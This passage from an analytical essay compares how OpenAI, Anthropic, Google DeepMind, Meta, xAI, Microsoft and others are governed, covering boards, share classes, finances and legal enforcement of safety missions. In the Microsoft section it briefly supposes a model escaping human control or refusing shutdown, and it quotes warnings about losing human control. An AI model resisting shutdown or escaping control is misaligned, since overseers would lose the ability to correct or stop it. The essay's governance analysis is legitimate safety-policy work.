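Other shareholders have one power over the board. According to Not For Private Gain's reading of the company's charter, a two-thirds vote of shareholders can also remove directors, though the other shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The group fears that investors could use this vote against directors who care too much about the mission. Such a vote would be hard to win without the Foundation. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the stakes at the recapitalisation as 26% for the Foundation, roughly 27% for Microsoft and 47% for everyone else. If every share carries one vote,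 investors opposed by the Foundation would have needed about nine-tenths of the remaining shares, including Microsoft's. Even if they had succeeded, the Foundation would have appointed the replacements. New share issues could make removal easier by shrinking the Foundation's percentage.

The Foundation's most direct power over a dangerous model lies with its Safety and Security Committee, which can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models", even when a model is within the company's own risk thresholds. This power is easier to use than the power to dismiss the chief executive, which the board used in 2023, because staff may tolerate a delayed product more readily than the loss of a leader they support.

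The committee still has to decide to step in. Stokel-Walker explains that under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal procedure for severe risks, a group of employees assesses each model and recommends safeguards, but the chief executive or his designee decides whether the model is safe enough to release. To step in, the committee's part-time directors would have to spot a problem that the company's own experts had missed or its chief executive had accepted. Not For Private Gain argues that they cannot do this without their own full-time staff and outside experts.

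The most serious objection to the Foundation's control is that mostly the same people sit on both boards. OpenAI lists eight Foundation directors, seven of whom, including Altman, also serve on the company's board. Two more directors joined both boards in July 2026: David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the financial company BNY. As Foundation directors, these people supervise decisions they made as company directors. Not For Private Gain warns that if they are loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's power to dismiss them means almost nothing. That power would then mostly protect them from large shareholders such as Microsoft.

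The attorneys general tried to limit the problem. The safety committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board, though he can attend its meetings and receives the same information as its members. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their duties. Delaware also required the OpenAI Foundation to appoint a second director who serves only the Foundation, within a year of the recapitalisation. In September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later worked on testing AI models for the US government. He also joined the safety committee.

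Christiano seems unlikely to approve whatever the company proposes. Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026) reports his view that rapid AI development could soon create a real risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of human control, and that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on course to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He can also recognise a weak safety argument from the company. But unless other directors have left, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sit on the company's board, so he and Kolter would need several of the nine to side with them before the Foundation could replace a company director. His appointment makes the safety committee more likely to ask hard questions, but does much less to make the Foundation independent of the company.

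### Money

OpenAI still depends on outside capital. *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) put the company's value at $852 billion in June 2026 and reported that it was still losing money. OpenAI also remains tied to Microsoft. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services as part of the recapitalisation, although Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply them.

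The Foundation has its own financial interest in the company. At the time of the recapitalisation, a safety decision that cut the company's value by a tenth would have cost the Foundation $13 billion, about half of the $25 billion it first committed to health research and "AI resilience" (protection against AI's risks). Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, presents this link as an advantage because the company's growth pays for the Foundation's charitable work. But directors can also cite that charitable work as a respectable reason to avoid safety measures that would lower the company's value.

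The old nonprofit also had an interest in growth, since it would have received all profits above the caps. But it would have received that money only after OpenAI had become enormously successful. Apart from that claim, it reportedly owned only about 2% of the company. The Foundation now gains or loses with every change in OpenAI's value.

The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares, which pays out if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Not For Private Gain worries that this rewards speed when caution would serve the public better. The effect may be smaller than the group fears. A tenfold rise over 15 years requires growth of about 17% a year. A short delay early on need not prevent that, but a disaster that led governments to shut the company down would. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant could bring, so outsiders cannot judge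 how strongly it might influence the Foundation.

OpenAI may also follow Anthropic onto the stock market. In June 2026 it filed confidential papers for a listing. In September, Altman ruled out a listing that year, calling it an "ill-advised moment" because of the work still to do on safety (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that advisers had recommended a delay because technology shares were volatile and SpaceX's shares had performed poorly after its listing, while Altman wanted a valuation of $1 trillion. Because OpenAI had both safety and commercial reasons to wait, the decision doesn't show much about which it would put first. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, Altman said that OpenAI still planned to list but gave no date, according to the Chinese financial site Eastmoney (2026).

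### Enforcement

Two state officials can enforce OpenAI's mission, which is an advantage over a PBC whose mission only its shareholders can enforce. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and her office identifies OpenAI's as "all of humanity". If the Foundation's directors let the company release a dangerous model for commercial reasons, she could sue them for breach of duty.

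California's memorandum adds specific promises to that general duty. The company must report publicly on its mission every year. Its senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's board must be available twice a year. Disputes go to a court in San Francisco. These terms let the state act on a broken promise without proving that directors violated OpenAI's broad mission.

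Outsiders have much less information. The committee's powers rest partly on a board resolution of September 2024 that OpenAI has not published. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well such a company is governed because the law requires little disclosure. The public therefore relies on the attorneys general to notice a failure, and they have many other duties. California also has an economic stake in OpenAI, and the memorandum opens with several paragraphs on the jobs, growth and tax revenue that the company brings to the state. An official who has to weigh a safety complaint against those benefits is less single-minded about enforcement than the legal duty alone would suggest.

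Musk, a co-founder and early funder of OpenAI, tried to enforce its original mission in court. He sued in 2024, accusing Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves. He wanted the court to remove Altman and undo the conversion to a for-profit business. OpenAI's lawyers replied that his donations had come without conditions. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-member jury in Oakland deliberated for less than two hours and found unanimously that he had sued too late. The verdict was only advisory, but Michigan Public (2026) reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed the case.

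The ruling was a victory for OpenAI but did not settle whether its restructuring was lawful. The jury decided only that Musk had missed a three-year deadline for suing, not whether OpenAI had violated its nonprofit structure (Fortune, 2026). According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, the jury also never reached the claim that Microsoft had helped with the alleged breach, or OpenAI's defence that Musk had acted improperly by trying to hire away its staff for a rival. Musk announced that he would appeal (The Decoder, 2026). Even if he wins, few others could bring a similar claim, because few people have given a nonprofit enough money, and the founder of a competing AI company is an awkward choice to protect OpenAI's mission. The case shows how easily a private lawsuit can come too late when an organisation moves away from its purpose in small steps over several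 years.

### How hard the arrangement is to undo

California's memorandum leaves the Foundation's board to decide whether to give up the Class N shares, and with them the Foundation's control of OpenAI. Investors cannot end that control. Before agreeing to a sale of control, a change in the company's mission or a serious reduction in its own rights, the Foundation must give the attorney general at least 21 days' notice and pay for any experts he hires to review the proposal. The memorandum gives him no veto, so to block a proposal he would have to persuade the directors to drop it or ask a court to stop them.

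OpenAI's record gives reason to take seriously the possibility that its directors will give up the Class N shares. In 2019, its leaders said they were committed "legally and personally" to the mission, but reserved the right to update the structure as the world changed. Six years later, the profit caps and the nonprofit's special authority over AGI were gone. Each change had a plausible defence, usually that OpenAI needed more capital to pursue its mission, and the directors could defend giving up the shares in the same way.

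Even so, the present arrangement is harder to dismantle than the previous one. In 2024, OpenAI could propose ending nonprofit control without breaking a specific agreement with either state. The safety committee's authority and the mission-only rule are now among the conditions on which both attorneys general agreed not to object to the recapitalisation. The California memorandum has no expiry date, and OpenAI can end it only with the attorney general's written consent.

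## What can Anthropic's trust do now that the company is listed?

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors who supervise the company's management. It can therefore replace a majority of the board, but it can't itself stop the release of a model. Since the listing in November 2026, the seven founders have controlled the shareholder vote that fills the other three seats. The Trust has no financial stake in Anthropic, whereas OpenAI's nonprofit controls OpenAI and owns about a quarter of it.

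### The design of 2023

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the original plan, in which a special class of shares would let the Trust elect a growing number of directors, reaching a majority within four years. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search, and those trustees would elect their successors for one-year terms. The Trust also received a right to advance notice of actions that could significantly alter the company or its business.

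Anthropic wanted the trustees to make sure that the company's leaders had reason to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks, or to secure them against attacks by foreign states, instead of putting speed to market above everything else. It did not expect the trustees to intervene in everyday decisions or commercial strategy. It called the arrangement an experiment that it was not yet ready to recommend to others. Because the experiment might fail, Anthropic gave shareholders a way to change the Trust without the trustees' consent.

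### The trustees and the limits of their role

Trustees still choose their colleagues by majority vote. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports from the final prospectus that they must notify the board's nominating and governance committee before they appoint anyone, and that they serve one-year terms, renewable without limit. A trustee who wants to confront the company therefore needs colleagues' support every year to stay in office.

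The nominations committee is less independent than it would be at most listed companies. Nasdaq exempts "controlled companies" from its rule that independent directors handle nominations, and Anthropic qualifies because the Trust chooses most of its board. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. She is a co-founder and the chief executive's sister. Management therefore learns whom the trustees want to appoint in time to object, although it has no veto.

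Accounts of the Trust's power over the company itself differ. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, says the Trust can block important decisions. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, points out that the prospectus expressly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. They choose directors and give advice. The Trust's right to advance notice of some actions may explain the disagreement. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found that the charter in force before the listing required Anthropic to warn the Trust before, for example, transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The trustees could then try to prevent the transfer, but only through the directors they had elected.

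If a launch were dangerous, the trustees could also replace any of their four directors who refused to intervene. Four of the board's seven votes would be enough to overrule or dismiss the chief executive. But the trustees would have to hear about the problem in time and have suitable replacements ready.

The Trust has not always kept its seats filled. Jay Kreps, one of its directors, resigned in May 2026, and loops found his seat still empty on 7 October. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the charter at the time, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. So for at least four months, the Trust was entitled to a majority but did not have one, and its three directors could not have outvoted management.

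### Five classes of share

Anthropic sold the public only one kind of share. Anthropic (2026) priced 980 million Class A shares at $83 each on 18 November, and trading began the next day. The cover page of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists four other classes, which exist mainly to keep votes apart from ownership:

| Class | Holders | Votes | Share of profits |
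|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, up to 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Amazon, Google, other business partners and the public benefit fund | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders, which holds the only share | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Trust, which holds the only share | Election and removal of four directors | No |
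| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The general vote covers shareholder resolutions and the three board seats that the Trust does not fill. The founders' single Class F share carries 50.1% of this vote, and the Class A shares together carry 49.9%, no matter how many are issued. An investor who bought every Class A share, including those the founders own, could therefore still be outvoted. Anthropic warns buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

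The founders' votes also no longer depend on their wealth. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, calculates that each founder could give away 98% of their shares and keep a say over the controlling vote, so they can carry out their pledge to donate 80% without losing control.

A majority of the founders must agree before they can use that control. If all seven remain, four can direct the whole 50.1%. If no majority forms, the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so a proposal with 60% of the Class A votes also gets 60% of the Class F votes. Outside investors would then have real influence, but they would not decide the outcome alone, because each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, adds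 that two charities have irrevocably given the chief executive, Dario Amodei, the right to vote their shares.

Outside investors lost a board seat in the listing. Previously, according to loops, holders of ordinary shares elected two directors, and investors with preferred shares elected a third. The general vote now fills all three seats, which gives the founders the seat that used to represent investors.

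Zinner notes that one of the Trust's four seats has an "additional approval requirement" but does not say who must approve. If the approval has to come from the founders or directors they elect, the trustees can fill only three seats on their own, one short of a majority. A dispute over the fourth could then split the board three to three, as the vacancy did in 2026.

### When employees decide

Class E shares give employees votes but no money. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described them as tie-breakers on some corporate issues, and Popular AI says they apply to specified protections in the company's structure. An employee who leaves for a competitor loses them.

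Employees' votes may settle a conflict between the founders and the trustees. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Anthropic's employees would have a formal vote, whereas OpenAI's could influence their board in 2023 only by threatening to quit.

It is hard to predict how employees would use it. Many chose Anthropic because of its mission, and they might refuse to help founders who wanted to weaken the Trust. The consent requirement would then protect the trustees. But employees also own a lot of ordinary stock and work for the founders every day, and few can know the trustees well. If the trustees dismissed a popular chief executive over a delayed launch, most staff would probably side with him, as OpenAI's did with Altman.

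### After the founders

The founders' control has no fixed end date. The Class F share lapses once their jointly owned company has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. Until then, a majority of the remaining founders can direct the share, so if only three were left, two of them could outvote all public shareholders.

When the share lapses, Class A shareholders will control the general vote and with it three of the seven board seats. Anthropic has arranged for them to fill these seats gradually, by dividing the board into three groups with three-year terms so that only about a third of the directors face election each year. Most large American companies have abandoned this system because it makes directors less responsive to shareholders. Anthropic has reason to want a defence against hostile takeovers because it has long worried about AI falling into the hands of authoritarian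 regimes.

The Trust's share never expires, and Mowshowitz expects the trustees to effectively run Anthropic once enough founders have left. The board would still need shareholders' votes to change the charter, for instance to drop PBC status. The founders hold the deciding votes now, but these will later pass to ordinary investors, who have more to gain from dropping the mission.

Anthropic has also prepared for the possibility that someone not committed to its mission acquires the Class T share. KSL reports that directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. That would preserve their duty to balance interests, but the board would answer to the share's new holder.

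### Can shareholders remove the Trust?

Under Anthropic's 2023 plan, most changes to the Trust needed the trustees' agreement. The exception was a set of "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough majority of shareholders change the Trust and its powers against the trustees' will. The required majority would rise as the Trust gained seats on the board. Morley and colleagues describe this power as a safeguard for shareholders against the trustees. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* treats it as a reason for suspicion, because nobody outside the company knew how large the majority had to be.

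Reports before the listing put the threshold at 85%, but the charter contained no such rule. loops found that turning the Trust's share into an ordinary one required the Trust's consent, and inferred that any way around the trustees had to be in the separate trust agreement, which was then secret. Anthropic published that agreement and the founders' agreement on 26 October 2026, among the 33 exhibits to its prospectus. The 85% figure predates the present share classes, so it may no longer apply.

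Even if it does, its effect depends on what the 85% measures. If it refers to the general vote, the founders start with 50.1% and would need another 34.9 points, or about 70% of all Class A votes, to remove the Trust. Nobody could remove it without them, so the Trust would be protected from investors but partly dependent on the founders' goodwill. If the 85% refers to ownership, including non-voting shares, Amazon and Google could block any attempt by the founders to remove the Trust. These two suppliers together own 28% of Anthropic, which leaves the other shareholders with only 72%.

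On Mowshowitz's reading, the threshold may matter less than it used to. If the founders can overrule the trustees with the employees' support, they do not also need to win over 70% of the public shareholders.

Some documents have not been made public. The old charter mentioned a voting agreement that the Trust had joined, and loops suspected that it might bind the trustees to appoint directors in certain ways. Rijo lists a stockholders' agreement among the exhibits but nothing called a voting agreement. Investors in private companies often let such agreements end when the company lists, so this one may no longer exist. Anthropic also redacted large parts of its supplier contracts, including chip prices and the revenue targets on which some of its funding depends.

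### Cash for a short delay, debts for a long one

The listing has given Anthropic enough money to be cautious for a while. Zinner reports that the company expects to keep about $117 billion, after fees, from the public offering and the accompanying private sale. Together with the $131 billion it held when it first filed, that makes nearly $250 billion. A delay that cost $10 billion in sales would use up about 4% of this.

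Anthropic's commitments, however, are much larger than its cash. They total roughly $900 billion over many years, almost all of it for computing power and the related buildings and equipment. Of that, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. The cash would cover that first year more than three times over, but the rest has to come from future revenue or new investors. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second. The company can probably get through one bad year, but if its directors concluded that AI development had to slow down for five years, they would have to renegotiate most of these contracts.

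The suppliers in these contracts are often shareholders too. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and an arm of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC bought the $26 billion of shares in the private sale. Those new shares are all Class N, so the buyers gained no general votes.

Their contracts give them a different kind of influence. Google can tie part of its promised funding to Anthropic's revenue. It bought $10 billion of shares at the listing, and Anthropic keeps that money whatever happens, but the purchase cut the further funding Anthropic could request from $20 billion to $10 billion. If a delayed launch caused Anthropic to miss a target, it might lose access to some of that remaining $10 billion just as its sales fell. Outsiders cannot judge how likely this is, because Anthropic blacked out the targets along with other contract terms.

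Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes, a form of debt, instead of cash as rent for chips. The notes normally carry 9% interest, or 13% during what the contract calls a "Breach Period", and the interest is added to the debt every quarter. At 9%, any debt Anthropic left unpaid would double in about eight years. The arrangement lets Anthropic conserve cash now, but it will need more revenue later.

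Zinner cautions that there is no evidence of a supplier using such rights to pressure Anthropic. But a supplier would not need to ask for anything, because directors know the contracts' terms and will consider the cost of a missed target when they decide whether to delay. Commercial capture could happen this way even at a company whose investors have almost no votes.

### Five per cent for the public

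In October 2026 Anthropic promised 5% of its stock to a new Public Benefit Fund. The fund received 846.8 million Class N shares, worth about $70 billion at the offer price. That is almost exactly what the company owes under its commitments in the first year. Anthropic says in the announcement, quoted by the blogger Reece (2026), that it might make "large donations to traditional nonprofits or direct distributions to specific populations".

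The sum would make the fund one of the largest charitable endowments in the world, but the fund has no general votes, so it cannot influence how Anthropic develops AI. It may share the gains if AI goes well, but it would make a catastrophe less likely only by spending its money on that. Its independence was also unclear at first. *Anthropic's 5% Fund Is Subject to Stockholder Approval* (2026), from the automated news site The Stochastic Parrot, noted that the announcement made the gift conditional on shareholders' approval, mentioned further steps of 2% without a baseline, and left open who would govern the fund.

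The fund gives the company a charitable argument for a high share price, as the OpenAI Foundation's stake does for OpenAI. But the people who choose most of Anthropic's directors, unlike the OpenAI Foundation, do not depend on that money.

### Who gains from the structure?

Anthropic presents its arrangements as protection from investors. Its prospectus calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* had earlier reported that the founders' extra votes were meant to insulate them from outside shareholders. The structure does provide this protection, since no investor can replace the board or force a launch by voting, however many shares it buys.

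But founders who care only about profit want the same protection. Lichtenberg, using data from the finance professor Jay Ritter, reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share. Ritter also looked at technology listings going back to 1980, and found that in the three years after listing, companies with several share classes returned roughly 19 percentage points more than similar stocks. Investors may therefore accept founder control because they expect it to make money.

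The Trust is the part of the structure that could restrain the founders, and whether it does so will depend largely on its trustees. Four were serving in October: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the listing to put growing pressure on the structure they oversee.

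Shah is the only one of the original five trustees still serving. Those who left include Paul Christiano, then head of the Alignment Research Center, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. None of the four current trustees made a career in AI safety research. Mowshowitz calls the Trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Anthropic's own remarks are consistent with this view, as when Daniela Amodei welcomed Bernanke by praising his ability to anticipate how AI will affect workers and economies.

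This kind of experience is useful. Bernanke led a public institution through the 2008 financial crisis, when he had to make costly decisions quickly and with poor information. Trustees with established careers elsewhere also risk little by disagreeing with Anthropic. Their job is to choose good directors, and they can ask experts about the technology. But the directors they have chosen have backgrounds similar to their own. The board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drugmaker Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. If Anthropic's technical staff played down a danger, neither the committee nor the trustees could easily tell without outside help.

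Founder control therefore describes the company best for now. The founders hold the general vote, two of them sit on the board, and they have the closest ties to the staff. The trustees can still dismiss the chief executive if they persuade their own directors, which the trustees of an ordinary founder-led company could not do. But the founders may have a legal means of overruling them.

### The five tests

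Anthropic's directors, like those of any public benefit corporation, must balance its mission with shareholders' returns. The Trust has the same purpose and must use its powers to ensure that the company "responsibly balances" these interests. Trustees who insisted that safety always override profit would exceed their mandate. OpenAI has a stricter rule on paper, which requires decisions about safety and security to consider only its mission.

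Anthropic's trust is better separated from the company it oversees than the OpenAI Foundation is. Anthropic (2026) describes the four trustees as independent of its management and investors, and none of them sits on the company's board, whereas most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also run the company they supervise. However, the Foundation's safety committee can halt a release directly, while Anthropic's trustees would first have to persuade the company's directors or replace them.

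The trustees own no shares, so they lose no money if Anthropic's value falls. But the company depends on rapid growth, and many of its suppliers, lenders and shareholders are the same firms.

*Enforcement.* No public official oversees Anthropic's mission the way two attorneys general oversee OpenAI's. Shareholders now need only about 24,000 shares, valued at the offer price, to sue over the balancing duty. The trust agreement is harder to enforce, because only the company and large, long-standing shareholders have the right to enforce it. If the trustees became too timid, most of those entitled to complain would benefit from that timidity. The public has to rely on disclosure. Anthropic plans to report publicly on its mission every year, which is more than Delaware law requires. Its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with a commentary by the Trust, which gives the trustees a regular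 opportunity to disagree with the company in public.

*Durability.* While the founders remain, outside investors would find the arrangement very hard to undo. The founders could undo it more easily, especially with their employees' support. Once the founders are gone, the Trust will keep its four seats, but public shareholders will control the general vote, and the company's commitment to its mission will depend on trustees nobody has chosen yet.

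## Are Google, Meta, SpaceX or the nonprofits an alternative?

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a body with a public mission that can choose most of the company's directors. Google, Meta, SpaceX and Microsoft have no such body. Two start-ups led by former OpenAI executives, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines, promise a different approach. The best-known nonprofits that train their own models are the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle and EleutherAI, which began as a group of volunteers.

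The table applies the five tests to all eight. Its entries for the start-ups reflect what was public at the beginning of 2026.

| | Legal purpose | Control | Money | Who can enforce a public purpose? | How hard to undo? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Ordinary company | Two founders, with 52.7% of votes | Its own profits | Nobody | Nothing to undo |
| Meta | Ordinary company | One founder, with about 61% of votes | Its own profits | Nobody | Nothing to undo |
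| SpaceX (xAI) | Ordinary company | Elon Musk | Investors and its other businesses | Nobody | xAI dropped its public purpose after 13 months |
| Microsoft | Ordinary company | Dispersed shareholders | Its own profits | Nobody | It can rewrite its draft code |
| Safe Superintelligence | For-profit with a stated safety mission | Founders and investors, on undisclosed terms | Investors | No known outsider | Depends on its leaders |
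| Thinking Machines | Public benefit corporation (PBC) | Its chief executive | Investors | Shareholders with a large enough stake | Board approval and a majority vote |
| Ai2 | Charity | Its own board | Gifts, a federal grant and Nvidia | State attorney general | Charity law protects its assets |
| EleutherAI | Charity | Its own board | Gifts and grants | State attorney general | Charity law protects its assets |

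### Google DeepMind's attempt to leave

Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory, in 2014. Two of its founders, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, later tried to make it independent again. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) relays the writer Sebastian Mallaby's account that the pair persuaded the investor Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion towards a spin-out. Lawyers and bankers then pressed Google for three years to allow it.

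DeepMind's leaders also proposed a partial spin-out and a legal structure that nonprofit groups use, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021). Google's parent company, Alphabet, ended the talks in April 2021. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead. 9to5Google had earlier described a reported arrangement under which DeepMind, not its parent, would control any artificial general intelligence it built. The terms are not public, and a subsidiary would struggle to enforce them against the company that appoints its managers.

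Independence would not have freed DeepMind from commercial pressure for long. Hoffman's pledge was less than 1% of the $141 billion that Anthropic had raised by October 2026. An independent DeepMind would have had to raise the rest from investors, as OpenAI did, or give up building frontier models.

Since then, DeepMind has moved closer to its parent. In August 2026, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become DeepMind's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist (Free Press Journal, *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul*, 2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations as a senior vice president who reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) quotes engineers who think the laboratory is losing its independence. Google disputes this and says DeepMind will keep separate leadership and research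 autonomy, but Pichai grants that autonomy and could withdraw it.

Kavukcuoglu said that DeepMind's mission "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity" would not change and that it must work with "absolute intention and velocity", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). No charter ranks that mission above speed.

Pichai answers to a board that Google's founders can replace if they vote together. Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), the document it sends shareholders before their annual meeting, reports that Larry Page holds 27.4% of the votes and Sergey Brin 25.3%, because their Class B shares carry ten votes each. In March 2026 Pichai received awards with a target value of $126 million that pay out according to the return on Alphabet's shares. Alphabet's outside directors must also hold at least $1 million of its stock, whereas Anthropic's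 trustees are not allowed to hold any stock in Anthropic.

### Could Google afford to be careful?

Google does best on the financial test. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that winning on models is "pretty existential" for OpenAI and Anthropic, whereas Google could do well without the best model. Because Google also sells advertising and cloud services and designs its own chips, it could survive a year's delay more easily than a company that earns all its revenue from its models.

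Google missed several release dates for its Gemini 3.5 Pro model in 2026, but these delays do not show that it would use this freedom for safety. The engineers who spoke to Nolan blamed a failure to prioritize coding, and described 60-hour weeks and a race to catch up. In 2022, Google declared a "code red" when ChatGPT seemed to threaten its search business. A company with other income can wait out a rival's better model, but it may rush if that model threatens this income.

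Google's reversal on military work shows how little a voluntary promise binds the company. In 2018, after staff protested against a Pentagon contract, Google pledged not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It removed the pledge in February 2025. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider, the safety researcher Alex Turner resigned, and London staff began a campaign for a union. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily but offered talks through Britain's conciliation service.

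People who care about humanity's long-term interest disagree about military AI, so the ease of Google's reversal counts against it, but the contract by itself does not. Nobody had standing to enforce the pledge, and the objecting employees' only leverage was that they were hard to replace. At Anthropic, staff can at least vote on changes to certain protections in the company's structure.

### Meta and its founder

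Mark Zuckerberg has more control over Meta than Page and Brin have over Alphabet. He holds 61% of the votes with roughly 13% of the stock, according to a shareholder proposal on the website of the Principles for Responsible Investment, an investor network (PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*). He is also chairman and chief executive.

He could therefore order a costly delay, and no investor could vote him out for it. Meta's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) reports a profit of $60.5 billion for 2025, so even a delay that cut profit by $10 billion would leave the company with five-sixths of its earnings. But like the head of any ordinary company, he would have to justify the delay as good for shareholders. If he instead ordered a dangerous launch, no trustee or nonprofit could replace him.

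Other shareholders dislike this arrangement. At the 2026 annual meeting, a proposal about the unequal voting rights won 26.5% of the votes, according to corpgov's *Meta AGM Results*. If Zuckerberg cast all his votes against it, at least two-thirds of the other votes were in favour. A proposal for oversight of how Meta uses data for AI won only 10.2%, probably well short of half of the votes that were not Zuckerberg's. Removing his control would therefore give power to investors who want more say for themselves but have shown much less interest in overseeing AI.

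Most of Meta's directors are independent, although Nasdaq does not require this of a company that one person controls. A committee on risk and strategy, created in June 2025, met twice that year. Another committee oversees privacy and product compliance, including for generative AI. Unusually, its members must meet independence requirements in an order from the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency. An independent assessor also reviews Meta's privacy practices every two years. The strictest check on Meta's board therefore came from a regulator, and it covers privacy rather than catastrophic risk.

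If Meta's shares with extra votes lose their majority of the vote, the company will automatically switch to a board with staggered three-year terms. Anthropic uses the same device, which could help protect its mission after the founders leave. At Meta it would protect whichever directors were in office.

### xAI's thirteen months as a benefit corporation

Musk's xAI once had a public purpose in its charter. It began as an ordinary Nevada company in March 2023 and became a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of the PBC, a month later. Its stated purpose was to have a "material positive impact" on society and the environment.

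On paper, Nevada's benefit corporation form was stronger than Delaware's. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* reports that Nevada law required a yearly assessment by an outsider and a public report, while Delaware requires only a statement to shareholders every two years. Nevada's attorney general can also sue a benefit corporation that drifts from its mission, according to the Future of Life Institute, while Delaware's cannot sue an ordinary PBC for doing so.

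In May 2024, xAI amended its charter again and ended its benefit status, according to state records cited in MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. Yet when xAI joined the litigation against OpenAI in November 2024, accusing it of abandoning a public mission, xAI still described itself in court as a Nevada benefit corporation. The Future of Life Institute found that it repeated the claim as late as May 2025.

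An official can do little with the power to sue if a company's owners can remove its purpose before anyone notices. OpenAI's commitments are harder to drop without notice because the company must warn California's attorney general before it changes its mission. xAI's owners had no such obligation, and the public did not learn that they had removed the company's purpose until more than a year later.

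SpaceX, a rocket and satellite company that Musk controls, absorbed xAI in February 2026. Musk has warned about the dangers of AI for more than a decade, and he might halt a model that frightened him. But that would be his personal decision, and structural alignment has to survive a change of leader.

### Microsoft's code for its models

Microsoft has no controlling founder, and its legal form includes no public mission. It trains its own models and owns a large stake in OpenAI. In September 2026 it published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which ranks human control above a model's capability and autonomy. Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down, and must leave a task unfinished if finishing it would require breaking the rules.

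These rules are useful for a model, but they do not bind the board. If a model always accepts shutdown, whoever runs it must still choose to shut it down, and Microsoft's directors would still have to decide whether to give up $10 billion in sales. The code could reduce the risk that a model escapes control, but it would not change the company's incentives to launch the model.

### Two start-ups with a different promise

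Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. The company said it would build only one product, a safe superintelligence, and that its business model would protect safety from short-term commercial pressure. This promise was more plausible than a similar one from OpenAI because the company had no products yet, and so no launches to rush or customers to lose.

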